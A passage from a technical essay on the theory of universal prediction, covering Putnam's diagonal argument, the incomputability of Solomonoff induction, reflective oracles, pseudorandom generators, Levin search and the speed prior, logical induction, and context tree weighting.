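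One repair is to keep separate counts for the bits that follow a 0 and the bits that follow a 1. The repaired predictor soon learns the alternating sequence, but the recipe now produces a different one, 110 followed by endless repetitions of 1100. A predictor that used the last two bits would learn that sequence, but the recipe would produce another that defeats it, and the same is true of every further improvement.

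Solomonoff's predictor M makes only a limited number of wrong guesses on each of these sequences. A program for the sequence consists of the defeated predictor's program plus a few instructions, so if that predictor's program is 5,000 bits long, M makes at most about 5,000 wrong guesses.

Putnam believed that scientists have a method that escapes the argument. They keep a list of hypotheses in the order they were proposed, and predict with the first one that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, building on earlier critics, replies that the method's success depends on the list. Any list that a computer can generate will miss some computable pattern, because otherwise the method would be a computable predictor that learns every computable pattern, which the argument rules out. And if Putnam allows hypotheses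 to come from outside the method, a Bayesian mixture could use them too.

Carnap instead argued that he only wanted to learn laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. When Putnam gave the example of a law that makes objects red at prime-numbered positions, Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider it. This defence is reasonable for anyone willing to give up universality. A computable predictor can learn every pattern in a suitably limited class, and the sequence that defeats it then lies outside the class.

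### Levin's escape

The argument also shows that no program can list all the computable sources and nothing else. If one could, a mixture over its list would be a computable predictor that converges for all of them.

The same problem arises with ordinary functions. Suppose a program could list all computable functions that take a whole number and always return one: f1, f2, f3 and so on. Define g(n) as fn(n) + 1. Since g is computable, it should be on the list, say as f7. Then g(7) = g(7) + 1, which is impossible. The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that sometimes run for ever without answering, because g(7) can then be undefined. A complete list of such programs exists, and a universal machine can work through it.

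Levin did the same for probabilities. His class includes the semimeasures that come from programs that stop printing. M belongs to this class and dominates every member of it.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies Putnam's recipe to M itself to show that M is not computable. If it were, the recipe would give a computable sequence, with a program of, say, 500 bits. By dominance, M would give every beginning of that sequence a probability of at least 2^-500, ignoring the usual constant. But the recipe picks bits to which M gives a probability of at most one half, so the first 501 bits would have a probability of at most 2^-501. These bounds are incompatible, so the sequence has no program, and M's failure to learn it does not contradict the convergence theorem.

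M is semi-computable, a weaker property than computability, which means that a program can approach M(x) from below. To do this, we run all programs in parallel and add 2^-length to a running total whenever a minimal program finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x).

But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities. In the earlier simplified example, where only three programs print 0101, the search might find the 8-bit program first.

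| Program found | Total for 0101 | Total for 01010 | Estimated probability of a 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, prints a 1 next | 1/256 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 bits, prints a 0 next | 5/256 | 4/256 | 0.80 |
| 7 bits, prints nothing more | 7/256 | 4/256 | 0.57 |

Neither total ever falls, but the estimate jumps up and then comes down. With a real universal machine, there is always another program to wait for. The estimates eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have, so the predictions are limit-computable.

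Leike and Hutter proved that no method can approach M's predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If a program could supply lower bounds on each prediction that rise towards the true value, we could use it to build a sequence by adding 1s until the lower bound for another 1 exceeds one half, then writing a 0, and repeating. Each search for such a point ends because M learns every computable sequence, including one that continues with 1s forever. The whole sequence is therefore computable, and M should learn it. But M gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often, so no such program can exist.

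Leike and Hutter show that Solomonoff's rescaled version, which removes the missing probability, also gives predictions that are no better than limit-computable. If we instead drop every program that eventually stops printing, the result is not even limit-computable on some universal machines.

### An estimate of unknown quality

Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable prediction as the output of an anytime algorithm. We can stop the computation at any time and take its current answer. That answer is close to the correct one if the computation has run long enough, but we do not know whether it has.

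Suppose the data are a string of 1,000 bits, and the shortest program found so far that prints it is 990 bits long. A 30-bit program has been running for a week and has printed nothing. If it prints the whole string tomorrow, it will have 2^960 times the weight of the 990-bit program, and its prediction will outweigh everything the search has found. It may also run forever without printing anything, and no general procedure can decide which will happen.

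There is also no computable rule that identifies when the estimate is within, say, 0.1 of M's true prediction. With such a rule, a program could compute every prediction to that accuracy and apply Putnam's recipe to the estimates to build a computable sequence. M would give each bit of that sequence a probability of at most 0.6, but the probabilities M gives to the bits of any computable sequence must converge to 1.

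A more powerful computer would face the same problem. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A machine with this device could compute M's predictions, but it could also generate new sequences that M cannot learn, and it could not compute a predictor that learned all of these. Sterkenburg points out that this repeats however strong an oracle we add.

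### How long must a good predictor be?

No computable predictor learns every sequence, but Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses program length to describe how much one can learn. His predictors guess the next bit rather than give probabilities, and they have unlimited time and data. A predictor has learned a sequence if every guess from some point on is correct.

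A short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0, for example, learns any sequence made of a million random bits followed by zeros. But no short predictor can learn all sequences up to a high complexity. Putnam's recipe turns a predictor of L bits into a sequence with a program of L + c bits, where c is the length of the recipe, and the predictor gets every bit of that sequence wrong. A predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must therefore be longer than n - c bits.

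Legg also shows that this is nearly long enough, by describing a working predictor of about n + 2 log2(n) bits. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and looks for one that agrees with the data. The difficulty is deciding how long to wait for slow programs, since some will never print another bit. Legg solves this by building in a number h, the count of programs that print for ever. To predict bit 101, the predictor waits until h programs have printed 101 bits, then follows one that matches the first 100. Early on, these h programs may include some that later get stuck. Once the sequence is long enough, only the h programs that print for ever are left, and the predictions become correct.

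For n = 20 there are about two million programs, and h takes at most 21 bits to write down. But no general procedure can compute h, and it can't be inferred from the data. Most of the predictor's length is therefore information about which programs get stuck. Making a predictor longer in some other way, such as by adding a million random bits it never uses, would not help.

The sequences that require a long predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce within 2^n steps, at least from some point on. This covers any sequence that a computer could generate in practice. However, the predictor is too slow to use, and limiting its running time would bring back the difficulty in another form.

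By Legg's last theorem, every consistent formal system of mathematics has a limit m such that, for any n above m, nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Suppose that n is a million and such a proof exists. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes this for some predictor, and output that predictor. The program needs only a description of the formal system and the number n, perhaps a few thousand bits in all. It would therefore be a short description of a predictor that has no description much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine.

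Legg concludes that beyond some point, developing very general predictors must become mainly experimental. That may be too strong. The theorem rules out proofs that cover every sequence up to a given complexity, but mathematicians can still prove strong guarantees for narrower classes of sources.

### A world that contains its predictor

The convergence theorem assumes a computable source. M's predictions are not computable, so the theorem does not cover a source that uses them. In effect, the theorem applies only when M's predictions do not influence the sequence being predicted.

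Suppose a town has two roads, and each evening a forecaster announces which is likely to be clearer in the morning. Drivers take the recommended road, so that road jams. If the forecaster uses an ordinary program, the program and the drivers together form a computable source, and an outside observer using M could learn to predict the traffic. But if the forecaster announces M's own predictions, the traffic follows Putnam's recipe for M. The theorem no longer applies, and M loses at least one bit every day.

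*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the same difficulty with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player is a deterministic program that can read the other's code. If each simulates the other, neither simulation finishes. If they could predict each other correctly, one of them would always do better by changing its choice. A halting oracle does not help, because it answers questions only about programs that do not use the oracle.

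Their solution is an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A program can ask it whether a given machine outputs a 1 with probability greater than p, even if that machine uses the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes or no at random, with any probability of each.

Consider a machine that queries an oracle about whether the machine's probability of outputting a 1 is greater than one half, then outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because the machine would always output a 0, and wrong if it always answered no, because the machine would always output a 1. Answering yes 70 per cent of the time also fails, because the machine would output a 1 only 30 per cent of the time, and the oracle would then have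 to answer no every time. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine's probability of outputting a 1 is exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle, which they call a reflective oracle, meets all such requirements at once, for every machine.

We can then mix over all machines that use a given reflective oracle, as M mixes over ordinary programs. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that an optimal predictor for this class belongs to the class itself, and that machines with the oracle can compute its predictions. The predictor's hypotheses therefore include a world that contains the predictor. Suppose a contrarian asks the oracle whether the predictor favours a 1, then outputs the opposite bit. The predictor's excess loss against the contrarian is now bounded,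 so its forecasts converge to the contrarian's true probabilities. This can happen only if the predictor settles on exactly one half and the contrarian's bits behave more and more like fair coin tosses.

Kusum also proves that the reflective predictor can learn a regularity that covers only part of the data. For example, it learns the repetition in a sequence where every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's rescaled version of M learns it too, but M itself can fail to, and Leike and Hutter's original proof relied on such a sequence.

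Reflective oracles remove the contradiction, but every machine in the world has to use the same oracle, and there are many to choose from. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must swerve left or right. Both going left is a stable outcome, and so is both going right. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is a reflective oracle for each outcome. The predictions therefore depend on the choice of oracle as well as the choice of universal machine.

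No one could build and consult a reflective oracle either, although some are limit-computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts this as a strength, because it gives an anytime algorithm for the reflective-oracle version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's ideas to choose actions. That algorithm would still not indicate when its answers were poor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also says that reflective oracles solve the problem of self-reference in a very general way, but finds that agents based on them still have major limitations. Another variant of AIXI, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future actions as well as its surroundings. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), it still does not model itself as part of the environment.

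### Gold standard or impossible method?

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* quotes Solomonoff as writing in 1997 that "despite its incomputability, algorithmic probability can serve as a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems of induction. Putnam's theorem gives this view some support. It shows that any method able to learn every computable pattern must be incomputable, so it makes little sense to fault M for being incomputable.

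M's total log loss can exceed a computable predictor's by at most a fixed amount, but a computable predictor's loss can exceed M's by any amount. On the first million bits of 101010..., Laplace's rule has a total loss of more than a million bits, while M's is only about the number of bits needed to specify the pattern.

Sterkenburg draws the opposite conclusion, that there can be no universal prediction method. No computable predictor beats M by more than a constant, so its defenders might call it the best possible method. Sterkenburg replies that this depends on which methods count as possible. If only computable methods count, M is excluded. If limit-computable methods also count, M is included but is no longer the best, because some limit-computable predictor correctly predicts the sequence that Putnam's recipe builds against M. We could give up on computability and ask only for convergence,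 but then a mixture over the computable sources alone would be enough, and its probabilities would sum to 1. M may look like a good compromise between Putnam's two conditions, he thinks, but one could equally say it satisfies neither properly.

Sterkenburg seems to be right that M is not a method, if a method is something a person or machine could follow. This doesn't refute Solomonoff's more modest claim that M is a standard of comparison, since we need not be able to carry out a standard. But in general we can only compute upper bounds on M's loss. If a compressor shortens a file to 400,000 bits, M's total log loss on the file is at most about 400,000 bits plus the length of the decompressor. The true figure might be 399,000 or 3,000, and we have no general procedure for finding out which. We can show that a predictor falls far short of M by finding a much better predictor, but failing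 to find one does not show that it comes close.

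## A pseudorandom stream: structure that a limited predictor cannot reach

A cryptographic generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long stream of bits that looks like coin tosses. To encrypt a message, the sender xors it with the stream, and a recipient who has the same seed regenerates the stream and undoes the xor. Suppose a generator's code is 5,000 bits long, and someone picks a 256-bit seed at random, keeps it secret and publishes a million bits of output.

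The code and seed together form a 5,256-bit program that prints the stream, so M's total log loss is at most about 5,256 bits. If the fair-coin hypothesis takes 20 bits, the correct program has equal weight in M after 5,236 bits of output, or about 655 bytes, and M predicts almost perfectly soon after.

Someone who already has the code, which is public for standard ciphers, needs even less data. She can start with equal weights on all 2^256 seeds. Each bit of output eliminates about half of those that remain, so after 276 bits the chance that any wrong seed survives is about one in a million. But checking all of the roughly 10^77 seeds would take about 4 × 10^51 years on a computer that tested a billion billion every second.

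A generator is secure only if there is no shortcut of any kind around this search, and some generators have one. In a linear feedback shift register, each new bit is the xor of certain bits among the previous 256. There are 2^256 ways to choose which bits to combine, and the output can look random if we only count ones, zeros and short patterns. But each new bit gives a linear equation in 256 unknowns, so after 512 bits a predictor can solve for the rule in a few million steps.

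### Why finding the pattern means breaking the cipher

Cryptographers define a generator's security in terms of tests, which are algorithms that take a string and output yes or no. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes on the generator's strings and how often it does so on coin tosses. A generator is secure if every feasible test has a negligible advantage, where "feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed length. The definition applies to families of generators with longer and longer seeds, because searching all the seeds of a single 256-bit generator takes a fixed, though enormous, amount of time and would therefore count as feasible.

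No feasible predictor can guess the bits of a secure generator noticeably better than chance. Suppose a predictor guessed 51 per cent of the bits correctly. Over a million bits of the stream it would be right about 510,000 times, but over a million coin tosses it would be right about 500,000 times, give or take a thousand. Counting its correct guesses would therefore distinguish the stream from coin tosses, which no feasible test can do if the generator is secure. This limit holds for any amount of output that the predictor has time to read.

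Andrew Yao proved the converse in 1982, and Goldberg and colleagues describe his argument. Suppose the first j bits of a 1,000-bit string come from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. If a test outputs yes 10 percentage points more often when all the bits come from the generator than when none do, each additional generator bit raises the rate of yes outputs by 0.01 points on average. The test's output therefore depends slightly on whether the next bit is correct. A predictor can guess that bit at random, then keep or flip the guess depending on the test's output, and it will be right at least 50.005 per cent of the time. Detecting structure in the stream is thus enough to predict it slightly better than chance, and a secure generator prevents both.

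The function that turns a seed into a stream must be one-way, easy to compute but infeasible to invert, because anyone who recovered the seed could predict the whole stream. Cryptographers also know how to build a secure generator from any one-way function. But nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle one of the main open questions in mathematics, whether there are problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. Cryptographers trust particular ciphers mostly because many people have tried and failed to break them.

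The generator with the right seed built in is a short, fast program for predicting the stream. If the generator is secure, the feasible predictor has no feasible way to find that program, even though it has enough data and the pattern is strong. For someone who knows the code, the first 276 bits and the next 1,000 have about 256 bits of mutual information, which is all the information in the seed.

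### Charging programs for their running time

In 1973 Levin described a way to search through all programs without deciding in advance how long to run each one. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* uses a version called FAST. In phase i, FAST runs every program of length l ≤ i bits for 2^(i-l) steps. Each extra bit of length halves a program's time, and each new phase doubles it. By the Kraft inequality, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, so all the phases up to i together take fewer than 2^(i+1).

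A program of l bits that needs t steps finishes in phase l + log2(t), rounded up. Levin's complexity Kt(x) is the smallest such phase number over all programs that print x, so FAST prints x within 2^(Kt(x)+1) steps. This is roughly 2^(l+1) times as long as the best program would take alone, and that factor depends only on the program's length.

The table shows the cost of finding programs that need 1,024 steps each, on a computer that performs a trillion steps a second.

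| Length of the program | Kt | Steps, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 30 | 2 × 10^9 | 0.002 seconds |
| 60 bits | 70 | 2 × 10^21 | 75 years |
| 100 bits | 110 | 3 × 10^33 | 80 trillion years |
| 256 bits (the seed, if the machine has the generator built in) | 266 | 2 × 10^80 | 8 × 10^60 years |

If some undiscovered program recovers the generator's seeds quickly, Levin's search will recover them too, because it runs that program along with all the others and can easily check a proposed seed by regenerating the stream. The search is slower than the program by a factor that doesn't grow with the length of the seed, but the factor is about 2^1001 if the program is 1,000 bits long.

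A better guess about which programs to try first would reduce this factor. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) reconsiders Levin's guarantees with language models in place of universal machines, since these models can encode probability distributions over programs. If a model gave the correct program a probability of 2^-20 instead of 2^-100, a search guided by the model would be about 2^80 times faster. But experience does not help in guessing a random seed. The probabilities that a guesser assigns to the 2^256 possible seeds add up to at most 1, so the correct seed gets a probability of at most 2^-256 on average.

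Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the search into a prior. His starting point is a postulate that the total probability of everything the fastest search can't compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. The resulting speed prior gives a string x the probability

S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^-i × (the sum of 2^-length(p) over the programs p that print x in phase i)

A program of l bits that needs t steps starts to count in phase l + log2(t). Its contributions from that phase on add up to about 2 × 2^(-2l) / t. Doubling the running time therefore halves a program's weight, and each extra bit of length divides it by four. Unlike M, the speed prior is computable, because the late phases have so little weight that we can ignore them. *The New AI* mentions a method that computes its predictions to any desired accuracy.

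The speed prior's total log loss on a sequence that a program of l bits prints in t steps is at most about 2l + log2(t). If a 5,256-bit program takes 100 steps to generate each bit, a million bits take 10^8 steps, and the bound is 2 × 5,256 + 27, or about 10,540 bits. The speed prior therefore also learns the pseudorandom stream. Its penalty on slow programs barely affects generators, because they are fast. So if secure generators exist, no feasible method can compute the speed prior's predictions.

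The speed prior also assumes that a deterministic program produced the data, which *The New AI* describes as a stronger and more radical assumption than Solomonoff's. A deterministic program for coin tosses has to contain the tosses. Since length counts twice, the speed prior loses about 2 bits per toss (unless we rescale its predictions), compared with 1 bit for the fair-coin hypothesis.

We could also mix over all programs of up to s bits and run each for at most t steps. This mixture is computable, and its total log loss exceeds that of any source in the class by at most about s bits, but it may take 2^s × t steps. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) similarly restricts the speed prior to programs of a fixed length so that the calculation ends. The LessWrong post *from slt to ait nn generalisation out of distribution*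 shows that a bounded form of induction over programs keeps a weaker version of Solomonoff's error bound and still depends only somewhat on the choice of universal machine.

### Predicting every efficient source

All these methods are computable but still need an exponential search. Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2026) constructs a universal predictor that avoids this search, assuming we can efficiently estimate time-bounded complexity.

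The predictor works for every source that a randomised program of at most s bits can simulate within t steps. The source produces m blocks of n bits each. Given some of the blocks, the predictor must generate a random next block. Its probability for any event must be within ε of the true probability, except in at most a fraction δ of cases.

The assumption is that an efficient randomised algorithm can take any string x and any time limit t and usually output a number between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n). Here n is the length of x, K^t(x) is its complexity with a limit of t steps, and O(log n) is a small multiple of log n. If a short program for x exists but is very slow, the two bounds may be far apart. Any number between them is acceptable, and the algorithm doesn't have to find a program for x.

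Given such an algorithm, Goldberg and colleagues report, the predictor runs in time polynomial in n, m, s, t, 1/ε and 1/δ. The number of blocks must be at least about

n² × s / (ε^6 × δ^5)

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. For a 100-bit source of single bits, with ε and δ both at 0.1, this is 10^13 bits, or more than a terabyte. With unlimited computing power, s / (ε² × δ) blocks are enough, which is 100,000 bits. Whether an efficient predictor could get close to the smaller number is an open problem, so the larger one may reflect the method of proof rather than a real cost of efficiency.

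The construction starts from the time-bounded universal distribution, which we get by feeding coin flips to a universal machine and stopping it after t steps. Drawing samples from this distribution is easy. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes an approach to learning that needs only approximate samples. Computing the probability of a given string is much harder. According to the paper, this is feasible, roughly speaking, exactly when one-way functions don't exist.

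Prediction requires samples that agree with the data so far. Drawing samples until one matches 300 random-looking bits would take about 2^300 attempts. If the assumption holds, an older method can produce matching samples in time exponential in the computational depth of the data, not their length. Depth is roughly the number of extra bits a description needs if it has to run quickly.

Suppose a source uses a 5,000-bit table that a 100-bit program could compute, but only in a billion years. Any fast description has to include the table, so the data have a depth of about 4,900 bits, and the older method may take 2^4900 steps. But once the table has appeared in the data, a fast program that can read the earlier data can copy it.

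Hirahara and Nanashima therefore divide the history into two parts. The distant part is advice, which every program can read without adding to its own length. The recent part is context, and only this part has to match the samples. The total depth of a source's output is usually at most proportional to s. If we cut the output into stretches and measure the depth of each one given those before it, the depths add up to at most the total plus a multiple of log t per stretch. With 1,000 stretches and a total depth of 4,900 bits, the average is at most about 5 bits plus that multiple of log t. Time exponential in log t is polynomial in t, so the method is fast for most stretches. The predictor can skip the rest, such as those where the table first appears.

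The context can't be too short either. Cutting the history into stretches adds a log loss of about log t per stretch, say 20 bits. Over a stretch of 2,000 one-bit blocks, that is 0.01 bits per prediction, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the typical error to about 0.06. If the whole history were advice and each stretch were a single bit, the extra loss could be up to 20 bits per prediction, which is too much to guarantee anything about the error.

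The assumption conflicts with standard beliefs about cryptography. Suppose we give the estimating algorithm our million-bit stream and a generous time limit. A fast program of 5,256 bits prints the stream, so the estimate can't be much above 5,256. If we give the algorithm a million coin tosses instead, K is at least 999,980 in all but about one case in a million, so the estimate is at least that high. The algorithm could therefore tell the stream from coin tosses, and the same test would break every generator. No other assumption can avoid the conflict, because anyone who could predict every efficient source could predict the stream.

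The theorem therefore describes what would be possible if cryptography were impossible. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with what mathematicians have proved. In one of them, Heuristica, problems with easily checked answers can be hard, but only in rare cases, and the estimating algorithm exists. In another, Pessiland, typical cases are hard but one-way functions don't exist. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) constructs strong learning algorithms for that world. Goldberg and colleagues call the assumption that one-way functions don't exist "seemingly implausible".

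### Treating a fixed pattern as chance

A predictor that can't find the seed should assign a probability of one half to the next bit being a 1, even though the seed already determines it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) provides a theory of such judgements. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as the claim that a very distant binary digit of π is a 1, before it has had time to prove or disprove them. We can think of each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices must not allow any trader with an efficiently computable strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

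*Logical Induction* calls a sequence of statements pseudorandom with frequency one half if half of them are true and no efficient strategy can pick out a part of the sequence where the proportion differs. If the inductor kept pricing the shares at 0.6, a trader could sell 100 of them for 60, pay out about 50, and repeat the trade indefinitely. The price must therefore approach one half. A second theorem covers statements that take a long time to settle, and requires a stable frequency only along subsequences in which each statement is decidable before the next one comes up.

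These theorems don't apply to our stream, because its seed is fixed. Some trader's strategy contains that 256-bit seed, so that trader can always buy the correct shares. The inductor must eventually learn the stream, although it may have to consider roughly 2^256 other traders first. It settles on a probability of one half only when no fixed efficient strategy can predict the sequence.

Shannon entropy doesn't measure how random the stream looks to a limited predictor either. If the generator is known and the seed is random, a million bits of output have an entropy of 256 bits, since processing the seed can't add information. Yet no feasible observer can tell them from a million random bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes a measure of information that depends on the observer's computing power. It is based on the model with the smallest sum of model length and log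 loss on the data, among those the observer has time to run. The information in this model is the "epiplexity" of the data, the structure that the observer can extract. The model's log loss measures what looks random to that observer.

Averaged over seeds, the best feasible model of the stream is essentially a fair coin, so the epiplexity is about 20 bits and about a million bits look random. A model that considered every seed would have a log loss of only 256 bits, but nobody could run it. If the best feasible model of another source takes 50,000 bits to state and halves the log loss on a million bits, that source has an epiplexity of 50,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues give the example of animal pictures with randomly shuffled pixels. These have high entropy, but a network trained on them develops no complex features.

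Epiplexity distinguishes between two kinds of data that entropy does not. But it depends on the time limit we choose, and finding the best model may again require an infeasible search. The paper also stresses that epiplexity measures information and doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on unfamiliar data.

### Does nature hide its seeds?

A secure generator defeats feasible predictors for nearly all seeds, not just a few unlucky ones. The worst case lies in the choice of source, because a guarantee that covers every efficient source must also cover ciphers, which people design to be unpredictable. Goldberg and colleagues use this point to explain why the success of machine learning doesn't contradict cryptography. Practical methods exploit regularities in natural data and are not known to work for every efficient source.

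Most natural processes probably leave more clues than a cipher does. In the alien message contest, readers noticed well before they knew the whole rule that some numbers were half of earlier ones. With a good cipher, a guess that gets 255 of the 256 seed bits right typically predicts the stream no better than a random guess, so a searcher can't tell when she is getting close.

A predictor can still learn other patterns in data that is partly pseudorandom. Suppose that in a sequence of a million bits, every second bit repeats the one before it and the rest come from our generator. A feasible predictor soon learns the repetition and loses about 500,000 bits in total, while M loses only a little over 5,256. Recorded internet traffic is a similar mixture, with predictable headers and encrypted contents.

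This doesn't show that natural data are easy to predict. Even some narrow classes of patterns have no learning method that is proven to be efficient. One example is circuits with two layers of threshold gates, which resemble small neural networks. A learner could fully determine the behavior of a circuit with n input bits by checking all 2^n possible inputs. According to Goldberg and colleagues, no known algorithm is guaranteed to do even slightly better, including quantum algorithms that can choose their own inputs.

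Hirahara and Nanashima also have a result about individual sources that needs no cryptographic assumption. They divide a source's output into short blocks and measure each block by the length in bits of the shortest fast program that can produce it given the earlier blocks. An efficient predictor of moderate accuracy exists if and only if the total of these lengths is, on average, at most the source's entropy plus the length of the source's program plus a small overhead per block.

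The pseudorandom stream fails this condition. A program for the next 100-bit block could contain the 256-bit seed, but it would then be longer than the block. Describing 10,000 blocks therefore takes about a million bits, although the stream's entropy is only 256 bits. For a source that meets the condition, the predictor's running time is n^(c/ε) for some constant c, so halving the permitted error squares the running time. Checking the condition for a natural source such as English text would require knowing its true entropy and the shortest fast descriptions of its blocks. Goldberg and colleagues say that the theory does not yet give guarantees for any actual language model.

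## Context tree weighting: an exact mixture over a small class

If secure generators exist, no efficient predictor can learn every efficient source. But some smaller classes of sources are regular enough that a computer can calculate the Bayesian mixture over them exactly, without search. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) describes the best-known way to do this, which comes from data compression. It predicts sources in which the next bit depends on at most the last D bits.

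The number of those bits that matter can depend on their values. In one of the paper's examples, the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was a 1. If the last bit was a 0, the bit before it also matters, and the probability is 0.3 after 10 and 0.5 after 00. We can draw such a source as a tree that forks on the last bit, then, where it matters, on the bit before it, and so on. Each leaf has its own probability of a 1 and stands for a context, which is the string of recent bits that leads to it. The predictor doesn't know the tree's shape or the probabilities at its leaves.

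### Eight bits by hand

The method counts the zeros and ones that have followed every context of up to D bits. From these counts, each node of the full tree gets an estimate:

probability that the next bit is a 1 = (ones + 1/2) / (total + 1)

This is a bolder relative of Laplace's rule. After four zeros and no ones, it gives a 1 a probability of 0.1, where Laplace's rule gives 1/6. Multiplying the estimates for successive bits gives the node's own probability for all the bits that have followed its context. The method then combines the nodes from the bottom up:

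weighted probability of a node = 1/2 × its own probability + 1/2 × (the product of its two children's weighted probabilities)

At depth D there are no children, so the weighted probability is just the node's own.

When D = 1 and the string is 01010101, preceded by a 1, the root covers all eight bits regardless of context. They are four zeros and four ones, so the root's own probability for the string is about 0.00107. One child covers the bits that follow a 1, which are all zeros, and assigns them probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8, or about 0.273. The other child covers the bits that follow a 0, which are all ones, and assigns them the same probability.

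| Hypothesis | Probability of the eight bits |
|---|---|
| A fair coin, for comparison | 0.0039 |
| The root alone, a coin of unknown bias | 0.00107 |
| The depth-one tree | 0.0748 |
| The mixture, half of each of the last two | 0.0379 |

The mixture's log loss is 4.7 bits, against 8 for the fair coin. By Bayes' rule, the depth-one tree now has a weight of 0.0748 / (0.0748 + 0.00107), or about 0.986. It assigns probability 0.9 to the next symbol being 0, while the root assigns 0.5, so the mixture's forecast is about 0.89.

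### Why the sum is cheap

Each increase of one in the maximum depth D roughly squares the number of trees in the mixture, because a tree is either a single leaf or a fork with any tree of maximum depth D − 1 on each side. For D = 1 to 5 there are 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees, and for D = 20 the number of trees is about 185,000 digits long.

The recursion sums over the trees without listing them. Suppose D = 2. After a 1, let a be the contribution from stopping and b the contribution from forking again, and let c and d be the same for a 0. The product (a + b)(c + d) equals ac + ad + bc + bd, with one term for each of the four trees that fork at the root. The factored form needs one multiplication instead of four, and the saving compounds at every level. Each new bit changes only the nodes that match the preceding bits, one at each depth from 0 to D, so with D = 20 the computer updates 21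 nodes per bit.

The halves in the recursion amount to a prior over trees. We can describe a tree by writing a 1 for each fork, a 0 for each leaf above depth D, and nothing for leaves at depth D, where no further fork is possible. The resulting code is prefix-free, and a tree with a code of length L has prior weight 2^-L, as in the universal prior. With D = 3, the three-leaf example above has the code 11000 and a weight of 1/32.

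Willems and colleagues also calculate the effect of giving every tree equal weight. With D = 8, each tree would start with a weight of about 2^-150, including the one with no forks, which has a weight of 1/2 under the original scheme. The preference for small trees therefore matters a lot when there is little data.

### The bound beside M's

Take any tree with L leaves and any probabilities at those leaves. On every string of n bits, where n is at least L, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that source's by at most

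length of the tree's code + L × (½ × log2(n/L) + 1)

The first term comes from dominance, using the tree's prior weight. The second is the extra loss from learning L probabilities from counts. For a million bits and trees with no leaves at the maximum depth, the bound gives the following values.

| Leaves | Code for the tree | Learning the probabilities | Total excess loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
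| 2 | 3 bits | 21 bits | 24 bits |
| 16 | 31 bits | 143 bits | 174 bits |
| 256 | 511 bits | 1,783 bits | 2,294 bits |
| 65,536 | 131,071 bits | 194,000 bits | 325,000 bits |

Like M's bound, this one holds for individual strings and doesn't require that a tree produced them. But M's excess loss stays within a fixed limit if the source is computable, whereas here the limit grows with n. On a million bits of 010101..., the depth-one mixture loses about 21.6 bits in total, and it loses another bit each time the data double, because the probability it assigns to the correct next bit approaches 1 but never reaches it.

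For most trees this comparison overstates M's advantage. If the probabilities at the leaves have no short description, M also has to learn them from the data, and Willems and colleagues show that their method attains the lower bound Jorma Rissanen proved in 1984 for such sources. The slow growth of the total excess loss also does little harm to the forecasts, because the excess loss per bit still falls to zero, and by Pinsker's inequality so does the average squared error.

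### What the trees leave out

Trees can capture some patterns that correlation misses. In the earlier stream where every third bit is the xor of the two before it, a tree that forks on the last two bits gives their xor a probability of 2/3. It can't reach certainty because two bits aren't enough to tell whether the next bit is one of the xor bits, but longer contexts help.

Context tree weighting predicts poorly when the rule requires counting past its context depth D. Suppose a stream consists of one zero and a 1, then two zeros and a 1, then three zeros and a 1, and so on. A short program can print it, so M makes few mistakes. With D = 24, once a run passes 24 zeros, the context is all zeros until the run ends, so the predictor can't predict when the 1 will come. In a million bits it predicts wrongly at the end of nearly all of the 1,400 runs and loses about 15,000 bits.

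Copying over a distance can be worse. In *That Alien Message*, the analysts' first discovery was that each bit tended to match the one 32 places earlier. A tree reaches that bit only by forking on the 31 bits in between, even if they are irrelevant, and so needs 2^32 leaves. The first grid has 2^22 bits, so at least 99.9 per cent of the leaves would still be empty when the stars stopped changing. (The real grid had other regularities that a small tree might find.)

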